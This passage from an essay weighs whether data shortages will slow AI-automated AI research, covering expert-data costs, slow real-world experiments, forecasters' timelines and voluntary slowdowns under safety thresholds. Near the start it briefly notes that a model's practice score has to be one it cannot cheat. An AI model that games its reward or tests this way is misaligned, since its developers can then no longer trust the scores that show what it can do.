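Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel was answering, thinks this skips the hard part, which is turning vague aims into reliable tests. Before a model can practise giving good legal advice, for example, somebody has to define "good" as a score that the model can't cheat. Wu regards this as most of the work of building general AI. Patel replies that some measures of general ability are already precise, such as loss on held-out text or how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game. He says better learning methods discovered with these measures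 should then help in other fields, just as the transformer was built for translation and now underlies nearly all language models.

Both could be right about different kinds of data. AI can probably make filtering and rewriting text much faster, because small trials give quick results. But those trials may favour filters that suit small models, so a company would still need some expensive large runs. By contrast, a reliable test of legal advice needs someone who knows what good advice is.

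Companies buy some of that knowledge. The research firm SemiAnalysis has estimated that they spend single-digit billions of dollars on human-made data. At an assumed $100 an hour, $5 billion would pay for 50 million hours of expert work. If the experts wrote 1,000 words an hour, they would produce about 63 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of Qwen3's training set. If they instead spent ten hours on each checkable problem, they would produce 5 million problems, about a hundred times as many as Cheng and colleagues trained their models on.

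Spending on this scale buys a lot of practice material but very little text. Some of the benefit will come only once. For example, a company can replace forum posts about proofs with step-by-step explanations by mathematicians, but after that it needs harder problems, which fewer people can write.

### Data that arrives at the speed of the world

Some data takes time to become available. A medical trial that follows patients for two years cannot produce two-year results in six months, regardless of how many AI researchers need them. Data on crop yields and bridge wear is limited in the same way.

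Suppose each round of an experiment takes nine months to run and three months to plan and analyse. If AI does the planning and analysis ten times faster, a round takes 9.3 months instead of 12, and research goes only 1.3 times as fast. Running a hundred experiments side by side would give more results in each round, but an experiment that depends on an earlier one would still have to wait for it. AI could help more by choosing better experiments, because finding the answer in half as many rounds would by itself double the pace.

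Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty with long projects. Cheng and colleagues trained their models for 200 steps, each using attempts by the latest version of the model. If every attempt were a real project lasting a year, those steps would take 200 years. Developers can simulate some of the work or reward intermediate results, but a simulated customer may not behave like a real one. In the September discussion with Patel, Beren Millidge mentioned this gap together with a failure to solve continual learning. If models also can't learn on the job, they will have no easy way to learn what the simulations leave out.

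These delays would slow progress in medicine and business more than in mathematics or programming. They would matter less if AI researchers first found ways for models to learn as much from a few examples as people do. A model that needed only ten real projects could get them from ordinary work.

### What forecasters expect

Patel has held both positions. Earlier in 2026, Patel, who had long complained that models lack basic learning abilities, expected superintelligence to be at least the better part of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

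The new forecast rests partly on METR's findings and partly on how quickly AI advanced in mathematics. Patel thinks AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method works, which it can test. Patel also cites figures from Anthropic, where Claude "led" more than 26% of the research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

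Patel still thinks that models lack the missing abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel says that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't do a video editor's job. But Patel has changed position on the likely remedy, and now thinks that AI systems which are good only at AI research could discover the learning methods that models lack, and could make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

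Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil describes the scenario that divides forecasters, in which a company has a fixed amount of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of non-synthetic data. Better AI makes more progress with those resources, which produces still better AI, until ten years of progress takes perhaps six months. Erdil puts the chance of this within three years at 10% to 20%, because the evidence does not justify a higher estimate, and gives 2040 as the median date for full automation.

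The disagreement is largely about how far cleverer research can replace data and computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest, puts the chance above 50%. He expects models to stop needing so much data fairly quickly once AI has automated the research. Tom Davidson also thinks data bottlenecks would not stop such a cycle, according to Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026).

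Even Erdil does not forecast anything close to a stall. For 2027 alone, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots to fold laundry at about human speed.

The AI Futures Project has the shortest timeline of these forecasters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

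METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Under their most aggressive earlier model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4%. They then tried several forecasting methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028.

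These methods agree fairly well, but most start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's figures about its own work. If progress at Anthropic turned out to be 1.3 times its earlier rate, which METR would not find surprising, several forecasts would move later together. Straight-line methods also assume that the current limits on progress will stay equally strong, so they would miss a shortage of good practice material that began to matter only in 2027.

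### Slowing down by choice

Developers may also choose to slow down. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a much slower pace, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on course to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. Pachocki's proposed limits on loss would also slow companies down.

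Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has made progress twice as fast as its best earlier sustained rate. In August, the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but in the private version of the same report it called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold; Cotra concludes from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. If companies act on such thresholds, fast progress could itself lead to a slowdown.

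To outsiders, a company's choice to wait could look like a shortage of data, because in both cases new models would arrive less often or improve by less. A company short of data would be using more computation for smaller gains, while one that had chosen to wait would have stronger models it had not released, or computing power it was not using to train new ones. Outsiders cannot tell the two apart from release dates and public test scores, so anyone trying to explain a slowdown in 2027 would need the companies' internal figures.
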